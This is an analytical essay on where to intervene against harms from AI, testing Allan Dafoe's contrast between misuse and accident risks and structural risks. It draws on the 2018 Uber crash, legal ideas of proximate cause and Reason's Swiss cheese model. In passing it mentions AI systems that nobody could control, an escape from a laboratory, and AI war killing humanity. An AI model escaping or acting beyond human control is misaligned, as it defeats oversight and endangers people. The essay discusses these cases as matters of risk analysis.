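# Where to intervene on harms from AI: the moment before deployment, or the structures that produce diffuse harm

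## The claim and the three ways of looking at AI risk

The governance of artificial intelligence (AI) covers the norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI systems. Much of the practical work in the field is deciding when to intervene between a system's first design and any harm it eventually does. A familiar choice is shortly before release, when a company's staff or outside testers look for dangerous behaviour and can still hold the system back.

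The political scientist Allan Dafoe has argued that intervening just before deployment suits some harms much better than others. Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI at the University of Oxford, and by 2025 he was directing work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He argues that when a person abuses an AI system or an engineer makes a mistake, somebody could usually have stopped the harm at a late moment. Other harms build up across a whole society from many people's reasonable decisions, and it is much harder to find such a moment for these. If he is right, even an excellent check before release would not prevent a large class of harms.

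### Misuse and accident

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay for the national security site Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that most people in the field divided AI risks into misuse and accident. Misuse means that a person uses AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent. Their examples were faked video made for political disruption and small drones that recognise targets and are used as moving bombs. In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Dafoe later added that the developers could in principle have foreseen or prevented the harm, so calling it an accident does not mean that nobody is to blame.

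People worried about misuse try to keep dangerous capabilities away from bad actors, for instance by reviewing research before publication. Those worried about accidents try to make systems interpretable, so that humans can understand why they do what they do, and robust, so that they don't fail catastrophically in unfamiliar conditions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both groups tend to look only at the last step in the causal chain, meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. As a result, both propose policies such as ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for the culprit.

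*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reports that analysts still often classify AI risks as either accident or misuse. It pairs intended harm with identity checks on customers and stronger security, and unintended harm with better accountability and the analysis of past failures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by who or what bears primary responsibility, on the grounds that this helps to find places to intervene. But besides misuse and misbehaving systems, it has a third class for "systemic" harm that emerges from complex interactions, which covers roughly what Zwetsloot and Dafoe had found missing.

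### The structural perspective

They called the missing part "structure", meaning the environment and incentives within which people make decisions. Their example was Europe's railways in 1914. The timetables interlocked, so a government that wanted to mobilise its army had to do so quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this contributed to the outbreak and scale of a war that many participants entered for defensive reasons and in great uncertainty. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Dafoe explained that whoever mobilised first gained a large advantage, and that a mobilisation was very hard to stop once it had begun. Nobody had misused the trains, and they worked as their builders intended. Dafoe added that no evaluation of the railway itself would have revealed the danger, because its effect on the war passed through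 so many other parts of society.

Historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged. They needed the example only to show how a technology can do harm by changing what it is sensible for people to do.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguished the structural perspective from the other two by asking what would have happened had one agent behaved differently. In a case of misuse, harm would be much less likely if the malicious person had different motives, incentives or access to the technology. In an accident, it would be much less likely if an engineer had been more patient, skilled or cautious. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this with an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope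 became so steep than what set the snow moving. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, explains that this is because many different people might set off the avalanche, and anyone who works on them one by one has to stop them all.

AI and structure can affect each other. Suppose that better processing of sensor data lets a state track its rival's previously hidden missiles and submarines. The rival would then have reason to fear that it could not strike back after an attack, and in a crisis that fear would push even a defensively minded government to escalate first. The resulting war might be fought without any AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this scenario is. Existing pressures also shape what people do with AI, and the result can look at first like an ordinary accident, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued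 of the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018.

The three perspectives overlap. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe said that structural risk lies upstream of the others, in the social conditions that make accidents or misuse more or less likely, and is not an exclusive category. He would also class some cases as neither accident nor misuse. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, legitimate leaders acted on behalf of their countries, with weapons that had no design faults, and their geopolitical position still led them to risk nuclear war.

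### Dafoe's passage of 2020

The claim about where to intervene comes from a later essay, *AI governance* (Dafoe, 2020), which Dafoe posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 17 September 2020. He wrote mainly for people concerned with the very long-term future, many of whom had come to the subject through the idea of superintelligence, a machine agent whose abilities far exceed those of humans. He presented two other views alongside it. In the first, an ecology of AI systems develops, some of them more like services or corporations than like agents. In the second, AI is a general purpose technology like steam power or electricity, and even mundane systems can alter the economy, politics and war.

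The copy of the essay at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford institute that then housed his centre, has the passage under a heading that names all three kinds of risk. The passage begins with the claim that many analyses treat risk primarily as misuse or accident. Both views place responsibility on a person or group who could have averted the harm through better motivation, caution or technical competence. According to the sentence at issue, the opportunity to intervene on these views is typically "causally proximate" to the harm, or close to it in the chain of causes, because someone had a chance to avert the disaster "right before the system is deployed or used".

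The word "typically" in that sentence allows for cases of misuse or accident where the best chance to intervene came much earlier. Dafoe was also describing where people find an opportunity when they think in terms of misuse and accident. This leaves open whether the opportunity is really there and whether it is the best one available.

His contrasting case was the combustion engine, which he said gave rise to risks including urban sprawl, blitzkrieg warfare, strategic bombers and climate change. Dafoe wrote that it is hard to fault any one individual or group for negligence or malice in such cases, and harder to see a single agent whose changed behaviour would have averted the harm or an opportunity to intervene close to it. A technology's impacts "may be diffuse, uncertain, delayed, and hard to contract over", and existing institutions often cope badly with the disruption.

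Economists call costs "hard to contract over" when they are hard to insure against or settle by agreement. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2022), a chapter for an Oxford handbook, gives the example of the costs that a new general purpose technology imposes on the people it displaces. These are often hard to contract over because they are hard to identify. A shopkeeper in a town centre in 1905, for example, could hardly have bargained with carmakers over the customers he would later lose to the suburbs.

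Parts of this appeared a year before the essay. In the talk *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe (2019) showed a slide about structural sources of risk that listed eight items, including diffuse harms and benefits, unclear responsibility and competitive incentives. Earlier in the talk, Dafoe had listed the same eight items as reasons why AI in general would be hard to govern.

In the 2020 essay, Dafoe also borrowed the term "risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord for anything that raises a risk indirectly, and argued that a risk factor can deserve as much attention as a more direct cause. He suggested, for example, that policies to reduce smoking may prevent more cancer deaths than investment in chemotherapy.

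### A plain causal chain

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI leads to harm as a chain of five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Society can intervene before each step, so the chain shows how early or late an intervention comes. In the paper's running example, a criminal uses a new general-purpose model to write phishing emails that trick a company's staff into giving him access to its systems. The initial harm occurs when he gets in. If he then sells an arms manufacturer's secrets to a foreign state, and the state uses them to build or defeat a weapon, any resulting deaths are part of the impact.

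To show what a check before release can do, the chain below divides development into smaller steps, because the decisions that matter are made during development or just after it.

| Stage | What happens | Step in Bernardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A company decides what kind of system to build, and for what purpose | Development |
| Training | Developers fit the system to data, which fixes its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour | Development |
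| Testing | Developers or outsiders examine what the system can do and how it fails | Development |
| Internal deployment | The company's own staff put the system to practical work, before or without a public release | No separate step |
| Release | The company makes the system or its weights available outside | Diffusion |
| Use | Someone operates the system in a way that could cause harm | Use |
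| First harm | The criminal gains access to the files | Initial harm |
| Wider impact | The stolen secrets change a weapons programme, and people die | Impact |

An intervention point is any place in this chain where someone could act to prevent or reduce the harm. The chain is a simplification. Bernardi and colleagues say of their own version that any real case has a huge number of causal steps, and that there are several equally valid ways to sort them into the stages. The order isn't strict either, since testing often continues after release, and a system can do harm inside the company without ever being released. Competition between companies has no row in the table. It affects people's choices in several rows at once, which is part of what makes a structural cause hard to place.

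### The argument in premises

With the chain in hand, Dafoe's contrast can stand as an argument:

1. People who analyse a harm as misuse or accident look for one agent who could have averted it.
2. That agent's chance to act lies just before deployment or use.
3. Acting there prevents the harm.
4. In structural cases, changing one agent changes little.
5. Structural effects are diffuse and delayed, so no such moment exists.
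6. No single agent is responsible for them.

Conclusion: for structural harms, intervention has to move elsewhere in the chain.

The first three premises together make the case for concentrating on the moment before deployment. The other three remove the basis for it. If no agent's conduct makes the difference, there is nobody in particular to persuade or restrain. If there is no last moment, there is nowhere to put the check, and if no one is responsible, it is unclear whom the law should hold to account.

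Dafoe asserts five of the six premises, all with more qualification than the list gives them. His version of premise 1 applies to "many" analyses and refers to a person or group, which is broader than one agent. Premise 2 includes his qualifier "typically", and it combines deployment and use, which may happen months apart and be carried out by different parties. The closest wording to premise 4 comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who applied it to "many situations" and presented it as a starting assumption.

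Premise 5 goes furthest beyond Dafoe's text. A harm is diffuse when it consists of many small effects or comes from many small contributions, and delayed when it becomes visible only long after the decisions that caused it. Dafoe wrote that the impacts of technology "may" be like this, and that a proximate opportunity is "harder to see". He did not write that no such opportunity exists, or infer this from diffuseness and delay. On premise 6, saying that it is hard to fault anyone for negligence or malice is a weaker claim than saying that no one is responsible.

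Premise 3 goes beyond what Dafoe reports. He says that people who think in terms of misuse and accident see a chance to avert the disaster, but he does not claim that those who take the chance will succeed. A policy built on that moment needs the stronger claim. A company with good motives can test a system early enough and still miss the fault, or find it and release the system anyway.

"Elsewhere" in the conclusion could mean earlier or later in the causal chain, or outside any one company's part of it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the chain was often much longer than analysts of misuse and accident suppose, and they found this hopeful because a longer chain offers more opportunities for policy. They looked mainly to norms and institutions that change many people's behaviour together. In 2025 Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that structural risks call for a society-wide solution, typically from government,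 and an international one where the risk crosses borders.

These arguments are compatible with checks before release. The 2020 passage ends with a call for all three perspectives, including misuse and accident, and Dafoe recommended a broad portfolio of work because he was unsure which dynamics would prove most important. If structure is upstream of accidents, as he later put it, a single incident may call for both a better test of the system that failed and less of the pressure that led its makers to rush the test.

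## Misuse, accident and the single agent who could have acted

According to premise 1, people who call a harm misuse or an accident look for one agent who could have averted it. This fairly describes how many analysts reason. The approach suits malicious harm quite well but unintended harm less well, because several people may each have had a chance to prevent the same accident, sometimes years apart.

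The labels "misuse" and "accident" each combine a claim about intent with a claim about whose conduct could have prevented the harm. In misuse it is the malicious person's conduct, and in an accident it is an engineer's. Neither definition specifies when someone could have acted. A shop might stop a man who wants to turn a drone into a bomb by refusing to sell him the drone, months before he planned to use it. An engineer may make a mistake at the design stage, long before it hurts anyone. Calling a harm misuse or an accident therefore doesn't imply that the best chance to act came late, so premise 2 needs its own argument.

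### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was still testing the car, and the operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the crash to show that an apparent accident can have structural causes. In their account, commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared an over-sensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe granted that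 more or better engineers might have helped, but thought career and market pressures had also raised the risk.

They published this nine months before the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adopted its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to the report, the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The system then classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her movements, so it could not predict her path correctly. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. The commentators who blamed the car's perception were therefore partly right, since it detected something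 in good time but failed to work out that a collision was coming.

Two design decisions then limited the braking. In an emergency, Uber's system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision. By then it couldn't, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

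The companies gave the NTSB technical reasons for these decisions. Uber said it had introduced the one-second delay because false alarms might cause needless extreme manoeuvres. Uber and Volvo both described the two braking systems as incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the car's brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. A worry about false alarms fits the story of an over-sensitive brake, but it doesn't show that the engineers had competitors in mind. Needless hard braking is also dangerous in itself. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had run into the back of the test car, though these figures don't show whether sudden braking caused any of these collisions.

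The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. The contributing factors included Uber's "inadequate safety culture", Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. The NTSB did not list competition or the chief executive among its causes and findings, so the claim about career and market pressure needs other evidence.

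Some of the decisions that mattered came well before that evening. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months earlier, and that the unit testing the cars had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. The table shows who could have acted and when.

| Who | What they could have done | When | Evidence that it would have helped |
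|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | Watched the road | In the last few seconds | Investigators concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact |
| Uber's managers | Kept a second operator in the car | Less than five months before | Investigators found that the change removed a safeguard |
| Uber's engineers | Left the Volvo's own braking switched on | When they designed the test car | In a Volvo simulation, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three |
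| Uber's engineers | Allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks | When they designed the software | Uber said that its later software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact |
| Arizona's transport department | Required a plan for dealing with inattentive operators | Before Uber began testing there | Investigators listed weak state oversight as a contributing factor |

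The estimates for the Volvo's braking and for Uber's later software come from the companies themselves, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Even so, the crash passes the one-agent test in several ways. The operator was the last person able to act, but an analyst who stopped there would miss Uber, which had the means to review how its operators behaved and, the NTSB found, rarely did so.

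Nobody had set out to hurt Herzberg, so someone who looked at the crash for misuse would find little to change and might at most punish the operator for neglecting her job. Treating it as an accident would mean improving the software and supervising the operators better, and Uber went on to do both. It put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away. It also kept the Volvo's emergency braking available while its own system was driving, evidently having found a way round the earlier incompatibility.

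A structural approach would mainly try to change the competitive pressure on every company that tests such cars, but some evidence weighs against giving that pressure too much weight here. Cruise, a General Motors affiliate in the same business, used two operators, so competition did not force companies to use only one. Uber's later improvements are weaker evidence, because by then a death and the suspension of its testing in Arizona had changed its incentives.

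The NTSB recommended measures that would reach every developer. It asked the federal road safety regulator to require safety self-assessments and evaluate them, and it asked Arizona to have experts review each application before granting a permit to test. A permit rule is a structural remedy because it changes the incentives of a whole industry. But the review takes place just before the cars go onto the road, very close to the moment that Dafoe associated with misuse and accident.

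### Negligence and known side effects

Several of the decisions behind the crash were neither malicious nor simply bad luck. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the machine learning researcher David Krueger (2023) objected that the labels "accident" and "misuse" obscure such conduct. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. Krueger expects companies to deploy AI irresponsibly unless regulation prevents it. He thinks calling the outcome an "accident" makes it sound unpredictable and absolves developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain, although almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thinks most people are just somewhat selfish, and willing to accept some existential risk in return for a large personal benefit.

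Krueger illustrated his point with a slide on legal notions of culpability, adapted from one by Henry Ashton. English criminal law, for example, recognises several degrees of fault between wanting a harm and causing it blamelessly. The definitions below are simplified, and the examples are hypothetical.

| Degree | The person's state of mind | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Acts in order to cause the harm | A criminal has a model write phishing emails |
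| Oblique intent | Has another aim, but knows that the harm is virtually certain to follow | A company launches an app knowing that it will expose some users' private data |
| Recklessness | Sees an unreasonable risk and takes it anyway | A developer finds a dangerous fault in testing and releases the system unchanged |
| Negligence | Fails to take the care that a reasonable person would take | A supplier never tests a diagnostic system on the kind of patients it will serve |
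| Accident | Takes reasonable care, and the harm happens anyway | A fault emerges that no reasonable test would have revealed |

The clearest misuse corresponds to intent. Dafoe's definition of an accident includes harm that developers could have foreseen or prevented, so it covers negligence as well as bad luck. Recklessness fits less well, and oblique intent may fit neither label if the system does exactly what its makers wanted. Krueger said in the comments on his post that a known side effect is not an accident. *The AI Risk Spectrum* classes some of this conduct as indifference, meaning that companies accept known risks when profits are at stake. It treats indifference, accidents and races between developers as factors that make any kind of risk worse.

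These degrees of fault call for different interventions, even when the same developer is responsible in each case. A negligent developer may not know about the danger, so a better test could be enough. A reckless developer already knows, so another test would add little unless somebody also had the power to stop the release.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Krueger that people get blamed for accidents all the time. The president's commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes also wanted to keep the distinction between an AI system doing what its designers intended and one doing something they never wanted. In his experience, newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone assume that somebody would be using it for that purpose, even after many corrections. He needed a pair of terms to explain that he meant a system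 nobody could control. Krueger conceded elsewhere in the discussion that "unintentional" would probably be a better word in most cases.

Byrnes did agree that accident and misuse are a poor way to divide existential risk. He imagined a war in which both sides use highly capable AI systems and humanity dies in the crossfire. The systems might have done what the generals asked, and neither side would have to be a bad actor. Krueger thought the example suggested that even intended and unintended outcomes are hard to separate, because the systems' designers would hardly have intended humanity's death.

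Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, was more concerned about the word "structural". He pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing. "Structural" sounded to him as if no specific person or organisation had been in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that people would conclude that developers need only be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

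The dispute over the word "accident" bears on premise 1. If Shah and Byrnes are right, the word leaves people free to ask who should have prevented the harm, as the premise requires. If Krueger is right about how people usually hear it, they assume nobody could have seen the harm coming and have no reason to look for an agent. Both sides argued from examples and their own sense of the language. Byrnes wondered whether dialect or profession might explain the difference.

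Blame is separate from the one-agent test. An engineer who cuts corners under pressure may deserve blame even if a colleague in his place would have done the same. Rob Bensinger, another participant in the discussion, saw a practical danger in focusing on developers' states of mind, because researchers who hear of "recklessness risk" may not feel reckless at work and so decide the warning is meant for someone else.

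### How collections of incidents and risks code causes

Records of actual harm help test these arguments. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Hoffmann (2025) examined more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection that depends on press reports. She identified six mechanisms of harm, then checked them against a random sample of 200 incidents.

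Three of the mechanisms involve somebody who intends harm. In "harm by design" that person is the developer, as with apps built to make fake nude images of real people. In misuse it is the user, as when members of the forum 4chan used a voice generator to imitate celebrities saying hateful things. In an attack on an AI system, an outsider tampers with or tricks the system. Hoffmann separates them because a remedy has to reach whoever intends the harm.

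The other three mechanisms are unintentional. An AI failure is an error, a malfunction or a biased output. In a failure of human oversight, the people supervising a system don't correct it. A system meant to catch cheating in an English test for immigrants to the UK flagged 97 per cent of the recordings as suspicious, and human reviewers still ruled more than half of the flagged tests invalid. Integration harm occurs when a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where people use it. Starbucks introduced software that matched staff shifts to the expected number of customers, which left workers with unpredictable hours and incomes. The software was neither used maliciously nor malfunctioning, so the harm falls outside misuse and accident as Zwetsloot and Dafoe defined them.

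An incident can involve more than one mechanism. The Tempe crash, for instance, would count as both an AI failure and a failure of human oversight. In the random sample, Hoffmann linked 89 of the 200 incidents to AI failures. In 48 others, she could not tell whether a user had misused an existing model or a developer had built one to do harm, so although there was probably a culprit, an outsider would not know which of the two to pursue.

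Hoffmann also found that unintentional harm is harder to trace to a cause, and recommended involving more people in preventing it. She accepts that negligence and reckless disregard fall between intended and unforeseeable harm. But outsiders seldom know what companies knew and decided, so she counted doubtful cases as unintentional. Her figures therefore can't show how much of the harm comes from the conduct that worries Krueger.

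An incident database also favours harms tied to an identifiable event. Journalists report what attracts attention, and Hoffmann suspects that integration harm is underrepresented as a result. She left out effects that rarely show up as separate incidents, such as the damage overreliance on AI may do to education. Anyone who relied on incident reports alone would probably overestimate how often harm can be traced to one agent.

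Another collection, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), covers risks that people have written about, whether or not they have happened. For the March 2026 version, the team, based largely at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), extracted 1,725 entries from 74 documents. They had enough information to code 1,480 of the entries by the entity that causes the risk, by intent and by timing.

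| What the coders recorded | Share of coded entries |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI system 42%, human 38%, interaction between them or unclear 21% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, the rest unspecified |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, both or unspecified 25% |

Attributing 42 per cent of the risks to AI systems leaves open who could have acted. Slattery and colleagues note that many of these risks call for human intervention in design, development or governance. They also define "intentional" unusually broadly, as any expected outcome of pursuing a goal. They would count a side effect that a company foresaw but did not want as intentional, while Hoffmann would probably call it unintentional, so the shares in the two collections are not comparable.

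The timing figures count entries in documents, so they do not show that 62 per cent of the harm from AI happens after deployment. If ten documents list biased hiring software and one lists an escape from a laboratory, the first risk gets ten entries and the second gets one, however likely or serious each may be. Slattery and colleagues did not record likelihood or severity, and they say that the right balance of attention would depend on evidence beyond their review.

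The coders also recorded when a risk occurs, which may be long after the best chance to prevent it. Uber's software did not allow for people crossing outside crosswalks. This flaw became deadly only on the road, but Uber's engineers could have corrected it while designing the software.

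## What makes a cause proximate, and when it is the best place to act

In premise 2, the agent's chance to act comes just before someone deploys or uses a system. Dafoe called such a chance "causally proximate". The closest cause of a harm is sometimes the best place to prevent it, but closeness alone gives premise 2 little support. "Proximate" has several meanings, and a cause that is close to the harm in any of them may be hard to change, or easy to change without doing much good.

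### Three senses of "proximate"

The "proximate cause" of a harm can mean the contributor that happened last, or the one with the fewest steps between it and the harm. Lawyers use the term for a cause close enough to the harm for a court to hold someone liable.

A cause can be far from a harm in time but only a few steps away from it, or the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* mentions a bomb that lies buried for many years before it explodes and injures someone. Whoever left it there acted long before the injury, but very little happened in between. The last few seconds before the Tempe crash, by contrast, contained many steps, because Uber's software kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg.

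The number of steps between a cause and a harm also depends on how finely the chain is divided. In the version by Bernardi and colleagues, the first harm comes three steps after development. If development is split into design, training and testing, and internal deployment is counted separately, the same harm comes six steps after design. Counting steps can still show which of two causes on one chain is nearer to the harm, and use is nearer than release in both versions. But the count has no natural cutoff at which a cause stops being proximate.

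### How courts decide that a cause is close enough

To decide causation, Anglo-American courts usually ask first whether the defendant's act contributed to the harm at all, and then whether it was close enough to count as a legal cause. For the first question, judges mostly use the but-for test, under which an act contributed to the harm if the victim would not have suffered the same harm without it.

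The but-for test resembles the one-agent test, except that the latter concerns the chance of harm. When nobody can prove what would have happened, courts sometimes, in effect, also consider the chance of harm. For example, if somebody destroys a tug's life preserver and a crewman later falls overboard and drowns, nobody can know whether his crewmates would have thrown the preserver far enough or in time.

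On its own, the but-for test counts too many things as causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the oxygen over England and Henry VIII's obesity were both probably necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada. The test also misses some causes. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither fire was necessary, so by this test neither caused the damage, a result that courts reject.

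The requirement of proximate cause shortens the list of causes. Under one common test, foreseeability, the defendant must have been able to foresee that the act would cause the harm. Defenders of this test say that it is unfair to punish people for harms they could not foresee, and that the threat of punishment cannot deter such harms.

Another version concerns the intervening act. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave an influential account of it in a 1959 book, also called *Causation in the Law*. As Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, explains, they argued that courts rely on distinctions people already make in ordinary causal judgements. Their account has three steps:

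1. A cause must at least be a necessary condition of the harm, or a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for it.
2. Among the many necessary conditions, only free, informed and voluntary human actions and abnormal coincidences of natural events count as causes. Everything else is background.
3. If another voluntary action or coincidence comes between such a cause and the harm, the earlier cause becomes background too.

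In a hypothetical case, a man sets explosives beside a prison wall to free some inmates, practically certain that the blast will kill a guard on the other side. He lights the fuse and leaves, but the fuse goes out. A stranger then relights it because he enjoys explosions, and the guard dies. Under the standard doctrine, the man who set the explosives did not legally cause the death. Yet the guard would have lived if that man had stayed at home, so anyone who wanted to prevent such deaths would have good reason to stop him.

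The English case of *Regina v. Blaue* shows that a later decision does not always break the chain of causation. Blaue stabbed a woman who then refused medical treatment on religious grounds, knowing that she would die without it. In 1975 the Court of Appeal upheld his manslaughter conviction. The stabbing passed the but-for test, and under an old rule attackers must take their victims as they find them. The court applied that rule to the woman's beliefs as well as her body, so the stabbing was the legally proximate cause of her death even though her refusal was closer to it. A court that asked only whether Blaue could have foreseen the refusal might have decided otherwise.

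Legal theorists disagree about whether proximate cause describes a real causal relation or labels a policy decision. Some rules were plainly policy, such as the "first house rule" that American courts followed for a time. Under this rule, a railway whose sparks burned down a whole town had to pay only for the houses that the sparks themselves had set alight. The rule was meant to protect a young industry from ruinous liability, but preventing the sparks would have saved the other houses too.

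Honoré's earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causation in the Law* (2005), describes a motorist who carelessly injures a pedestrian, whom a hospital then treats wrongly. Critics would ask directly whether the hospital should bear the risk of its own mistakes, rather than whether the bad treatment was abnormal enough to break the causal chain. Honoré also mentions a proposal by the legal economist Richard Posner to place responsibility on whoever can avoid the loss most cheaply, even if that person did not cause the harm. Posner's proposal is much closer to the question of where to intervene, because it concerns what people can do about a harm and at what cost.

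Legal closeness matters for premise 2 because the premise does not distinguish deployment from use. Suppose a criminal uses a newly released model to write phishing emails and commits a theft with them. On Hart and Honoré's account, the release becomes a background condition because the criminal's free and voluntary act comes between it and the theft. A court that relied on foreseeability might still hold the developer liable, perhaps along with others. Neither ruling would settle whether withholding the model would have been the best way to prevent the theft.

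### Why the last step may be a poor place to act

The last step before a harm may come too late to prevent it, as when Uber's software registered an emergency in Tempe. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that AI can also be among the structural causes of a harm whose proximate cause has nothing to do with AI. A check on the AI system just before release may then miss the system's connection to the harm.

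The psychologist James Reason developed a more general argument from accidents in hazardous industries and medicine. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) distinguishes active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with a patient or a system. At Chernobyl, for example, the operators broke the plant's procedures and switched off successive safety systems. Latent conditions are weaknesses created by the decisions of designers, builders, managers and procedure writers. They can lie dormant for years, and the decisions behind them need not have been mistakes.

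Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each alarm, procedure or human check is a slice with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice stops the hazard, so an accident normally happens only when holes in many slices line up. Latent conditions make this more likely in two ways. Time pressure, fatigue or understaffing lead people to make errors, while design faults and alarms that nobody trusts leave lasting holes in the defences.

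In the Tempe crash, the operator's inattention was an active failure, while Uber's removal of the second operator had created a latent condition.

Reason thought that organisations put too much effort into correcting individuals. The same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people, and he cites a finding that some 90 per cent of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless. The form of an active failure is often hard to foresee, but he believed that organisations could find and remedy latent conditions before an accident. He compared active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming even when people swat them, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed. He recommended both draining the swamps and building better defences, so his argument is compatible with a strong final barrier.

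A shared latent condition can matter so much because it makes several safeguards more likely to fail at once. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random. Suppose that a company has three safeguards against releasing a dangerous model, and that each independently fails 10 per cent of the time. All three then fail together 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If commercial pressure raises each failure rate to 30 per cent, because testers have less time and managers overrule reviewers more readily, the joint failure rate rises to 2.7 per cent. That is 27 times the original rate, although each safeguard fails only three times as often.

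The table compares some hypothetical responses to that pressure.

| Response | Failure rate of each safeguard | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30%, 30%, 30% | 2.7% |
| Restore only the last safeguard to its old standard | 30%, 30%, 10% | 0.9% |
| Undo half of the increase in every safeguard | 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.8% |
| Improve only the last safeguard until the original joint rate returns | 30%, 30%, 1.1% | 0.1% |
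| Remove the pressure | 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.1% |

A company that worked only on the last safeguard would have to make it fail about a ninth as often as it did before the pressure began. This favours acting on the pressure, if someone can. But restoring the last safeguard to its old standard achieves almost as much as undoing half of the increase everywhere. The company might be able to restore that safeguard in a few weeks, but it can't abolish competition.

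The calculation also depends on the safeguards failing independently at any given level of pressure. If the pressure is present half the time, each safeguard fails 20 per cent of the time on average. All three fail together 1.4 per cent of the time, rather than the 0.8 per cent obtained by multiplying these averages, because the failures cluster in periods of high pressure. Three safeguards inside one hurried company therefore offer less protection than one would expect from their separate failure rates.

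### When blocked mechanisms return in another form

In Reason's analogy, the mosquitoes keep coming because the swamp remains. The sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan made a related argument about health in *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease* (1995). In the nineteenth century, poor people died younger than rich people partly because of bad sanitation and infectious disease. Public health reforms later removed much of the danger from both in wealthy countries, but poor people there still died younger, now more often from conditions linked to smoking, diet and other newer risks.

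Link and Phelan explained this by the resources that come with social position: money, knowledge, power, prestige and connections. These help people avoid whatever threatens their health at the time. When doctors discover that a habit is dangerous or develop a new treatment, people with more resources tend to benefit sooner. Link and Phelan called social position a fundamental cause because it affects many diseases by many mechanisms and remains linked to health when those mechanisms change. If they were right, blocking one mechanism after another may never close the health gap.

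Phelan, Link and colleagues tested the theory in 2004, using a US study that had followed about 370,000 people for nine years. They reasoned that resources should help less against diseases that nobody knows how to prevent or treat. As they predicted, social position was less strongly linked to deaths from less preventable causes. This supports the claim that resources protect people by letting them use medical knowledge. It is less direct evidence for replacement, because the researchers compared causes of death and did not observe a new mechanism replacing a blocked one.

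The psychologist Linda Gottfredson objected in 2004 that the fundamental cause might be intelligence, which could help people reach a better social position and look after their health. If so, giving people more money would improve their health less than Link and Phelan supposed. Link, Phelan and colleagues replied in 2008 with data in which education and income still mattered after controlling for intelligence. As this exchange shows, several distant causes may fit the same pattern of harm, and a policy aimed at the wrong one will do less good than expected.

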